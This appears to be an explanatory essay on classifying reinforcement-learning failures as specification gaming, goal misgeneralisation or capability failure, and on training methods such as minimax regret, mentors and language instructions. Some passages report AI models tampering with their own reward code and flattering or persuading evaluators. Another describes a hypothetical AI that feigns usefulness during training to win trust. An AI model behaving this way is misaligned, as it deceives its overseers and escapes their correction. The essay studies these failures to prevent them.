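Once the designer has established that a behaviour is unwanted, classifying it takes three steps:

1. Work out what the reward function, exactly as written, gives for the unwanted behaviour and for the intended behaviour in the same level.
2. If the unwanted behaviour earns at least as much, the failure is specification gaming.
3. If it earns less, check whether the agent has kept its skills. If it has, the failure is goal misgeneralisation. If it hasn't, the failure is a capability failure.

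How a policy's return compares with another policy's matters more than its size. In the earlier example with 4 keys and 2 boxes, the keys-first policy opens both boxes if it has time, so its return looks good until the designer compares it with the alternating policy's.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checks the agents' skills with two further measurements. The first is their return in levels that do not separate the two goals, where they performed well. The second is their return in levels that do separate the goals, measured with a reward function that rewards the proxy. The results suggested that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

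Richard Ngo gives a similar classification in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, but counts a poorly rewarded behaviour as goal misgeneralisation only if it is also undesirable. The condition matters when the reward function is faulty, because an agent might then receive less reward for doing what its designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only goal-directed behaviour and a low return, so such an agent could count as a failure under it.

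The procedure also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that "cheats" by gaining control of the reward mechanism. The recorded return would then be high even if the reward function as written gave the AI's behaviour a low return. Ngo puts such tampering in a separate category.

### The boat race and the keys game

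OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example of specification gaming, in which an agent plays the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim.

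The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movement to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players. This is specification gaming because the unwanted behaviour scored more than the agent could have by completing the course normally.

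Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*. A potential-based reward starts from a number Φ(s) for each state s, such as a measure of progress towards the finish. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that travels in a circle loses as much on one part of the lap as it gains on the rest, so a full lap earns no net reward. The boat's targets, by contrast, gave new points on every lap.

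The keys game gives no reward for collecting a key, so a detour for a surplus key can only waste time. Further training in levels with surplus keys would therefore push the key collector towards the boxes, whereas further training in the lagoon would make the boat better at circling.

Some agents earn a high return by exploiting the environment instead of the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. They distinguish systems that game a training signal from systems that break constraints their developers thought the environment imposed, though they say the categories overlap somewhat. Both kinds are specification gaming under the procedure above if the behaviour earns a high return, but a developer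 may find it easier to fix a flaw in the environment than to rewrite the reward function.

### Why the remedy differs

A designer who misclassifies a failure may spend effort on a change that doesn't fix it. Suppose the designer of the keys game blames the reward function and subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every key the agent picks up. In the training level with 2 keys and 4 boxes, the alternating policy and the keys-first policy both pick up two keys and open two boxes. Without discounting, each now earns 1.8 instead of 2, so the penalty doesn't favour either policy during training.

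The opposite mistake is to treat the boat's circling as poor generalisation and train the agent on more courses. If those courses also have reappearing targets, circling may earn the most points there too. OpenAI instead suggested changing where the agent gets its objective. The agent could imitate human players, learn from human ratings of its play, or infer from many similar games that the goal is usually to finish.

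These remedies would do less for the key collector. A recording of a person playing in levels with scarce keys shows them taking nearly every key, which fits both the goal of collecting keys and the goal of opening boxes. The designer needs to either change the agent's inductive bias or add levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues advise designers to make sure that the scoring function is good before they try to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

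Capability failures need different treatment. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and scoring those outcomes with a learned reward model. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, they can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

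### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming to incorrect feedback and goal misgeneralisation to *underspecified* feedback, which is correct but fits more than one goal. They call a task a *training goal* if the model performs it well in training without further tuning, and a *test goal* if the same is true in the test setting. When a goal misgeneralises, the intended goal and the proxy are both training goals, but only the proxy is a test goal. This definition covers any learning system, whereas Langosco and colleagues' applies only to reinforcement learning.

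Their main example is an agent that other researchers had trained in a simulated 3D world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it is sometimes accompanied by an expert bot that visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared. It received no reward for following, though its training included a separate exercise in predicting the bot's relative position.

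Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent usually earns in this world by doing nothing or moving at random, so its skill made the outcome worse. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

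The reward function penalises the unwanted behaviour, and the agent still navigates well, so under this procedure the failure is clearly goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal, which is harder to check. They list two capabilities for this agent, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent, but not working out the order alone. The classification therefore depends on how quickly further training would teach the agent to do that.

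In the game with apples, shields and monsters, an agent may keep collecting shields after all the monsters are gone. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the full length. Agents trained on 100 steps, which was long enough to include times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. So running an agent for longer can be enough to expose a wrong goal.

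Another game has no separate test. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops and goes on learning indefinitely. With n trees left out of a maximum of 10, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The probability that a new tree appears is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared most of its grids completely, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability to zero, the trees never grew back. Continuing to learn during deployment therefore does not protect an agent whose mistakes are irreversible.

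The trees also complicate the first step of the procedure. Chopping the last tree gives a reward of 1 immediately but loses far more later, so a designer who adds up rewards over too short a period would conclude that the behaviour scores well.

In an experiment without reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was, even though its instructions said to give the answer once all the values were known. None of the samples had shown an answer without a question before it.

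The simplest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns a user's taste in flights by finding weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain the user's past choices. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain the same choices. The table applies both sets of weights to one choice from the example and to a new, invented choice.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
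|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: taken | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: refused | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: refused | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: user's favourite | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: assistant's pick | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

The user took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be expensive and leave at night. The assistant correctly learned to avoid stops, but the data did not show whether the user liked expensive night flights or merely put up with them.

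Shah and colleagues extend the idea to image classifiers. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to label images malignant if they contained a ruler, so they suggest that its goal could be described as detecting rulers. This description is possible but adds little to saying that the classifier relied on a spurious correlation. Describing a goal is more useful in the sphere world, where "follow the partner" predicts a long series of actions.

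Several of these examples were designed to show the failure. They demonstrate that it can happen in quite different systems but, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, reveal little about how often it happens.

### InstructGPT and the missing refusal

The hardest case to classify is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The older GPT-3 continued the prompt with more questions like it.

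Shah and colleagues speculate that InstructGPT's training contained few harmful questions. If so, the model would have received as much approval for pursuing the goal "give an informative answer" as for "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". On this account, the model misgeneralised its goal. However, OpenAI had told the labellers, the people who judged the model's answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. They might have preferred harmful advice to a refusal, in which case the feedback was at fault.

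The classification therefore depends on how the labellers would have scored a polite refusal. If they would have preferred the refusal to the harmful answer, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, and if not, it is specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the scores would have been noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and others marking it down. Shah and colleagues therefore call the case only a "possible example" of goal misgeneralisation.

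A developer could run this test by showing labellers the advice and a refusal side by side. If 80 out of 100 preferred the refusal, the result would be fairly clear, but a 50-50 split would be inconclusive. The labellers would need to follow the instructions used during training, since using newer instructions that put harmlessness first would measure a different reward.

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the labellers' judgements, then trained InstructGPT on the model's predictions rather than directly on the judgements. If the labellers would have preferred a refusal but the reward model gave the advice a higher score, the failure is goal misgeneralisation relative to the labellers and specification gaming relative to the reward model. A designer has to decide whether the labellers' judgements or the reward model counts as the reward function before applying the procedure.

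### Inner and outer alignment

Researchers often describe the same division as one between *outer* and *inner* alignment. Shah and colleagues explain it with three objectives. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, the *design objective* is what they use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is what best describes the system's behaviour. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, as in the boat race, where the designers wanted the agent to finish the race but trained it on points. Inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In the keys game, the designer wants the agent to open boxes and rewards it for doing so, but the agent goes for keys.

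Rohin Shah later argued that it is a mistake to sort failures in general this way, and gave two scenarios to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one, a company trains an AI to write code changes and rewards it when human reviewers accept a change. The reviewers judge every change correctly during training. After release, the AI forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. The other scenario is the same, except that the AI planned this during training and wrote useful code only to win trust.

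Most of the researchers called the scenario without the plan outer misalignment, and almost all called the scenario with the plan inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because the plan only adds information to the first scenario. If adding it makes the failure clearly inner, the first scenario cannot be clearly outer.

The design objective is hard to identify. If it is "write code that reviewers judge useful", the failure is inner, but if it is "get reviewers to accept the code", the failure is outer. Forced acceptance never occurred in training, so the rewards actually given don't determine which objective is correct. Ngo similarly argues that when the environment changes greatly, even human evaluators may find several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function. The keys game avoids this problem because a program calculates the reward in any level.

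The first step of the procedure applies the reward function to the level where the agent failed. Another objection to this step is that a reward the agent never received in training cannot have shaped the agent, so it cannot have caused the failure. This objection applies even when the designer can find out what the reward would have been.

One alternative is to check only whether the trainers ever rewarded something they should not have during training. The boat's trainers did and the key collector's did not, so this test gives the same answer in the clear cases. One researcher used it to defend the division, and counted both code-writing scenarios as inner misalignment because the AI was never rewarded for acting against its programmers' intentions. But the answer changes if good feedback means rewarding useful code only when the AI wrote it for the right reasons, because by that standard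 the trainers of the AI with the secret plan gave it bad feedback.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes asking how much the designer would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. The failure is outer misalignment if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and inner misalignment if a strong inductive bias would have produced the behaviour anyway.

This test can give an awkward result in the keys game. With a penalty of 0.1 for picking up a key while already holding one, the alternating policy would still have a return of 2 in the level with 2 keys and 4 boxes, but the keys-first policy's return would fall to 1.9. The penalty might well prevent the failure, even though the original reward function was correct. It would also apply when an agent sensibly takes two keys that lie side by side.

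### What the distinction is still good for

Shah accepts that the boat race is a clear case of specification gaming and the coin game a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. For other failures, he recommends asking how good the feedback was and which situations the training covered. These questions lead to the same two repairs, better feedback and more varied training, and nobody has to assign the whole failure to one cause.

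*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the division on similar grounds. It separates specification problems from generalisation problems because their technical solutions tend to be very different, but acknowledges that the two kinds of problem often interact and amplify each other.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two sources of misalignment, and gives an example that combines them. Researchers trained language models in environments that rewarded minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code for their own reward. The faulty rewards explain the flattery, but generalisation explains how it led to tampering. A developer could therefore correct the rewards and also test how far the gaming generalises.

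In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in the goal that a person gives the model (misspecification) from errors in what the model learns from its training data (misgeneralisation). Their example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Persuasive wrong answers earned approval, so the procedure based on returns would also identify the feedback as the source of the error.

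Their category is broader than a faulty reward function, because it includes a user's badly worded request to a model that has finished training. Changing the reward function would not fix the request. Their example of goal misgeneralisation is the coin agent, which they describe as going to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues' test with a permeable wall suggests instead that the agent had learned to keep moving right. Under either description it is still goal misgeneralisation, because the agent runs past the only object that gives a reward.

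## Training methods that separate the reward from the proxy

If the reward function is sound and the agent still collects surplus keys, the designer has to change the training. The most direct remedy is to train on levels where pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. But a designer who has not thought of the proxy will not add such levels on purpose, and a random generator may produce only one in every few thousand.

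In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study training methods that find the rare levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy and repeat them. The generator must be able to produce levels that expose the proxy, but the designer does not have to name it. Other researchers have tried to do without such levels by letting the agent ask for help, stating the goal in words, or learning several candidate goals and choosing between them later.

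### Which levels count as distinguishing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level cannot discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally, because that earns the highest possible reward. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

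The constant C sets the minimum return an agent must lose by pursuing the proxy for a level to count as distinguishing. In the earlier example with 4 keys and 2 boxes, an agent that values a key at 0.4 and a box at 0.6 opens the second box at step 12 instead of step 8. At a discount factor of 0.999, this delay reduces the return by about 0.004. The level is therefore distinguishing if C = 0.003. If C = 0.01, it belongs to neither class, because the loss is greater than zero but less than C.

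The definition requires only that "at least one" proxy-optimal policy do badly on the true goal. Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese in a maze, but walls cut it off from the corner that serves as its proxy. All policies are then equally good at reaching the corner, including one that avoids the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But a mouse that seeks the corner might still eat the cheese, and training on the level would then do nothing to correct it.

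### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. A policy that does badly in rare levels can still have a high average. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose regret is lowest under whichever distribution of levels is worst for it:

minimise over policies π: the maximum over level distributions Λ of regret(π, Λ)

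This amounts to a game between the agent and an *adversary*, a second algorithm that chooses training levels to maximize the agent's regret. If the agent neglects boxes when keys are plentiful, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by choosing levels with surplus keys. The agent then trains on those levels, where opening boxes sooner earns more reward.

Training never finds an exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow a tolerance ε. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and write α for the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. They prove two theorems:

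1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best return there by more than β × C.
2. Every policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret falls short of the best return in deployment by at most ε.

Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, C is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.02, and a policy that always pursues the proxy loses slightly more than 0.5 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, well within the tolerance, so training for average return may produce this policy. Its average loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Minimax regret training rules the policy out because its regret is above 0.5 when an adversary chooses only distinguishing levels. Any policy that meets the tolerance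 under minimax regret training loses at most 0.02 in deployment.

With these numbers, the average training loss would stay within the tolerance until about 4% of the levels were distinguishing. But like Friedl and colleagues' result, the first theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely.

The second theorem follows from its assumption that the agent observes the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

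Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every distribution must be within ε of the minimax regret optimum, so the guarantee nearly restates the aim. A tolerance of 0.02 in the worst case is also far stricter than 0.02 on average, and the same amount of training may meet the average tolerance without coming near the worst-case one. Whether regret training helps in practice depends on how well an algorithm can find the worst levels.

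### Why the adversary should not simply look for low returns

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the agent earns least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this and found that it ruined training. The agent earns least in mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and it learns nothing there because no action earns a reward. In the game with cheese in the corner, these mazes made up about 80% of the levels the adversary chose for most training mixes, but only about 18% of newly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed poorly even in levels that did not separate the two goals.

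An adversary that can measure regret gains nothing by choosing an unsolvable maze. The best possible return in such a maze is zero, so an agent that earns zero has no regret.

### The experiments

The researchers built three games on a 13-by-13 grid where each free cell has a one-in-four chance of becoming a wall. In the first, cheese in the top left corner gives the reward, and going to the corner is the proxy. In the second, the cheese lies on a dish, and going to the dish is the proxy. In the third, the keys game, non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 boxes, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 boxes. This classification is approximate because it ignores the layout and any objects the agent cannot reach.

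Each training distribution mixed the two kinds of level. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the researchers also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every agent on newly generated levels of the distinguishing kind. All the agents learned through PPO, and the methods differed in how they chose levels:

1. *Domain randomisation*, the ordinary method, draws a new batch of levels from the fixed mix for each round of training.
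2. *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. In some rounds it draws new levels from the mix and only estimates the agent's regret in them. In others the agent trains on stored levels, and the method updates their estimates.
3. *ACCEL* does the same but also edits the levels that the agent has just trained on. It makes 12 random changes, such as adding a wall or moving a key, and stores the edited level if the agent's regret there is high enough.

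In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed the number of keys or boxes, so editing could produce more levels that distinguished the reward from the proxy only after ACCEL had found one.

PLR and ACCEL need an estimate of regret. One estimator, which works in any environment, subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other subtracts the current average from the best possible return, which a program calculates from the map. This calculation is feasible in these small mazes but rarely elsewhere, so the researchers included the second estimator to simulate better estimators than are now available.

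Under the published settings, ordinary training on the keys game ran for 400 million steps and drew about 3 million levels. If 1 in 100,000 of those levels had surplus keys, the agent would have met only roughly 30 of these distinguishing levels, each in a single round of training. ACCEL drew a similar number of new levels, but it could store, copy and edit each distinguishing level it found while the agent's regret on that level stayed high.

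### What the agents learned

Ordinary training failed in the keys and corner games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the reward from the proxy. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The agents had kept their skills. To check for the proxy in the keys game, the researchers recorded the average number of keys the agent carried, because an agent with more than three keys in a level with three boxes has collected more than it can use.

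Letting an agent see the whole maze is not enough to prevent the failure. Wichers had expected a full view to make the failure less likely, but ordinary training still produced it in the new keys game, where the agents had that view.

The regret-based methods usually did better. In most cases they selected distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them, and in the corner game all of them prevented the failure when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing. The most advanced combination, ACCEL with the exact best return, prevented the failure in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the weakest of the regret-based methods overall.

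Even so, in the tests that moved only the cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that some agents failed to collect it at certain positions.

Longer training could in principle have the same effect as better levels, because it reduces the tolerance ε. In the dish game, at a share of 1 in 1,000, ordinary training gradually overcame the failure after 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training produced less robust agents after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. The regret-based methods needed more computing time for the same number of training steps, because they also run the agent on levels just to estimate regret. In the keys game, each run took about 110 minutes instead of 60.

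The dish game also shows how much the outcome can depend on how the agent perceives the proxy. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers put the dish in six of them and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. With the dish in a single grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. Adding copies of the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

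### Why estimated regret failed in the keys game

In the keys game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The estimator compares the agent's return with its best return so far, so it leaves out any reward the agent has never obtained. Even an unskilled agent with a key will open some boxes by accident when a level has many, but it seldom does when there are few. In levels with few boxes, its best return so far may therefore be far below the best possible return, which would make the estimated regret too low.

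The numbers in the following table are invented and ignore discounting.

| | 3 keys, 10 boxes | 10 keys, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Most boxes that any agent could open | 3 | 3 |
| Most boxes that this agent has ever opened | 3 | 1 |
| Boxes that it now opens on average | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| True regret | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Estimated regret | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An adversary that relies on the estimates keeps the first level and discards the second, which the agent needs. ACCEL then makes the mistake worse by filling its store with edited copies of the first level. Ordinary training doesn't have this bias, because it keeps drawing levels that distinguish the reward from the proxy at their natural rate.

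The theory allows for an imperfect adversary, but the guarantee weakens as the adversary's levels fall further short of the highest possible regret. If they fall short by up to 0.3, the bound in the earlier example rises from 0.02 to 0.32.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second network to find out what return is possible, or using the critic's predictions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the guarantee behind the approach differently. If the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level. That guarantee would be enough in the corner game, where solving a level means reaching the cheese. It would be less useful in the keys game, where an agent can collect every key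 first and still open all the boxes it has time for.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, favouring those that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. It uses learnability instead of regret because calculating regret exactly requires the optimal policy, which is unavailable in complex environments. A simple version of the learnability score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves a tenth of the time scores 0.09, and one it never solves scores 0.

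Choosing training levels by learnability could help an agent that sometimes reaches misplaced cheese by accident, but it gives no priority to levels where the agent always ignores the cheese, which are the clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation. Nobody had tested learnability against this failure when Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their results.

### What the regret guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the agent can train in distinguishing levels. When the generator produced none, PLR had nothing to select, and ACCEL with its usual edits had nothing to copy. A version of ACCEL with freer edits could prevent the failure even then. In the keys game, one of its edits made either keys or boxes scarce, with equal probability. This shows the value of a broad range of levels, but whoever wrote that edit already knew that the ratio of keys to boxes mattered. A designer without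 that knowledge would have to vary many properties of the environment and hope to include the relevant one.

The second assumption is that the reward is correct in those levels. The keys game easily meets this assumption, but in other environments a reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare situations. Regret training, which is meant to prevent goal misgeneralisation, could then cause specification gaming. If a bug lets an agent earn extra points in a few odd levels, a well-behaved agent has high measured regret there, and the adversary will keep presenting those levels until the agent exploits the bug.

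The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, the agent has a single attempt, and nothing shows which door is right. Every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5, so reducing regret below 0.5 in any other level does not improve the training objective. With a tolerance of 0.02, the bound for deployment levels without this uncertainty is 0.52, which would permit the policy that the earlier example ruled out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with a refinement of minimax regret that Michael Beukman and others published in 2024.

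Regret also measures only how far an agent falls short of the best outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that such a measure cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one, and proposes comparing the agent with a *baseline value*, the value that would result if nobody deployed an agent. In the keys game this baseline is zero, because no box opens by itself. The agent cannot earn less than zero, so a key collector can waste an opportunity but cannot do damage. By contrast, the sphere-visiting agent that followed a bad guide earned less than it would have by standing still.

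The same paper adds a second reference point, *orthogonal value*, which is the value that results when the course of events is unrelated to what people want. The paper counts an outcome as more catastrophic the further performance falls from the baseline towards this lower value. A shortfall of 0.45 could therefore mean a smaller benefit in one environment and the loss of most of what people had built in another, and the regret theorems don't distinguish between the two.

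### Asking a mentor for help

When no levels that separate the reward from the proxy are available before deployment, the agent might still notice that its surroundings have changed and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. One agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second agent, the mentor, was trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere, and the mentor chose its next action whenever it asked for help.

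The researchers did not penalize the agent for asking for help. They compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin when it had help on a given share of steps. Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action to determine when it asked. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, set so that the least confident 20% of training steps fell below it.

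All five methods did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall, having already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. With a threshold set at the least confident 20% of steps in training, it asked on almost exactly 20% of steps in the new levels. Its confidence had hardly fallen, so it may not have noticed the change.

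Trinh and colleagues then tried anomaly detection. They trained a separate network to map familiar images close to a central point, so that an image's distance from this point measured how unusual it was. The method barely beat the uncertainty methods when applied to the raw game images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It worked better when applied to the agent's internal representation.

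However, neither approach beat asking the mentor for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step clearly outperformed the uncertainty methods and roughly equalled the better anomaly detector, probably because random requests bring in the mentor early in the level, before the agent has run past the coin. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from having a competent mentor play some of the moves, and little from the agent's ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

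To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two helpers directly in the changed levels to decide at each step whether to use the agent's action or the mentor's. Both greatly outperformed every other method, though this training would be impossible in a real deployment. The first helper received the game image and called the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation and called the mentor more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). It tended to call the mentor near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

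Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not include the coin. This fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates in Langosco and colleagues' agent. The evidence is indirect, though, since the second helper might have settled on ledges because they were easier to learn. A probe trained to detect the coin from the agent's activations would be a more direct test.

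If the conclusion is right, it is a serious problem for any method that relies on the agent's own uncertainty. Training did not require the agent to represent the coin separately from the end of the level, so the agent does not treat a misplaced coin as unusual. An agent in the keys game might detect the change sooner, because it has to perceive both keys and boxes, and the first image of a test level shows an unusual number of each. But the whole level would then look unfamiliar, and the agent might ask for help at every step.

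### Stating the goal in words

In his 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Giulio Starace gives the agent an instruction such as "go to the key" along with its observation. Its policy is therefore π(a | s, Z), where a is the action, s the state and Z the instruction. Training on many instructions is meant to teach the agent that the instruction determines its goal.

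Starace regards goal misgeneralisation as a result of confusion about causes, and doubts that more varied training will always cure it, because a designer who doesn't know which correlation is spurious cannot be sure of breaking it. The proposed alternative is to describe the task more fully. A reward is a single number, so it compresses the designer's intention more than a sentence does. Writing H for the amount of information in a message, Starace expects that

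H(reward) < H(sentence) ≤ H(intended task)

A person who reads the instruction "open the boxes" in the keys game can distinguish the intended goal from collecting keys, but the agent has to learn what the words mean from its training. If the instruction appears only in levels where keys are scarce, the agent might learn that it means "collect keys and open any box on the way". The instruction helps only if other tasks have taught the agent what "open" and "boxes" refer to, for instance by sending it to a box when there are surplus keys nearby. Such a task would itself be a kind of level that distinguishes the two goals.

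*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) studied agents in a simple environment where the designer could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and their choice between goals was often inexplicable. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment acted as unintended instructions, and it tries to identify which features led to which goal.

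In the later paper *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a language model supplies the missing information. It examines a maze agent's policy and proposes situations where the policy might fail. The language model then judges how the agent behaves in those situations, and these judgements are used to train a reward model for further training of the agent. The agents pursued the intended goal more often in new mazes, especially when the intended goal and the proxy were already somewhat distinguishable. With this method, the original reward need not be available in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy. The designer still needs a language model that proposes the right situations and a simulator that can produce them.

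A language model's training text can include descriptions of good behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports preliminary experiments in which researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on fictional scenarios where an AI chooses the aligned action. They did this after general training on text and before reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The order matters because the later rewards might strengthen the disposition the stories encouraged or replace it with another.

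### Learning several goals and choosing later

If the training data fit two goals, a designer can try to learn both and choose between them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this idea to the coin game with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. They do not publish its details, but they place it among methods that look for different explanations of the same data. One published method of this kind trains a network with several outputs. All the outputs must fit the labelled examples, and a training penalty discourages related predictions on unlabelled examples.

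Their procedure had four stages:

1. The agent trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end and learned which situations gave a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with misplaced coins for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward.
3. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
4. A person looked at an example image for each candidate and picked the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of that reward.

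The researchers also trained a cautious agent to maximise the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels and, for comparison, ran a simple program that always moves right, with or without a jump.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
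| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent can pick up the coin without looking for it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract this baseline and report that ACE beats it by 16.2 percentage points, more than four times the ordinary agent's margin. A single human choice and some practice raised the success rate by 12.6 points, but ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. In some levels, ACE turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, so at least part of the improvement reflects a different goal.

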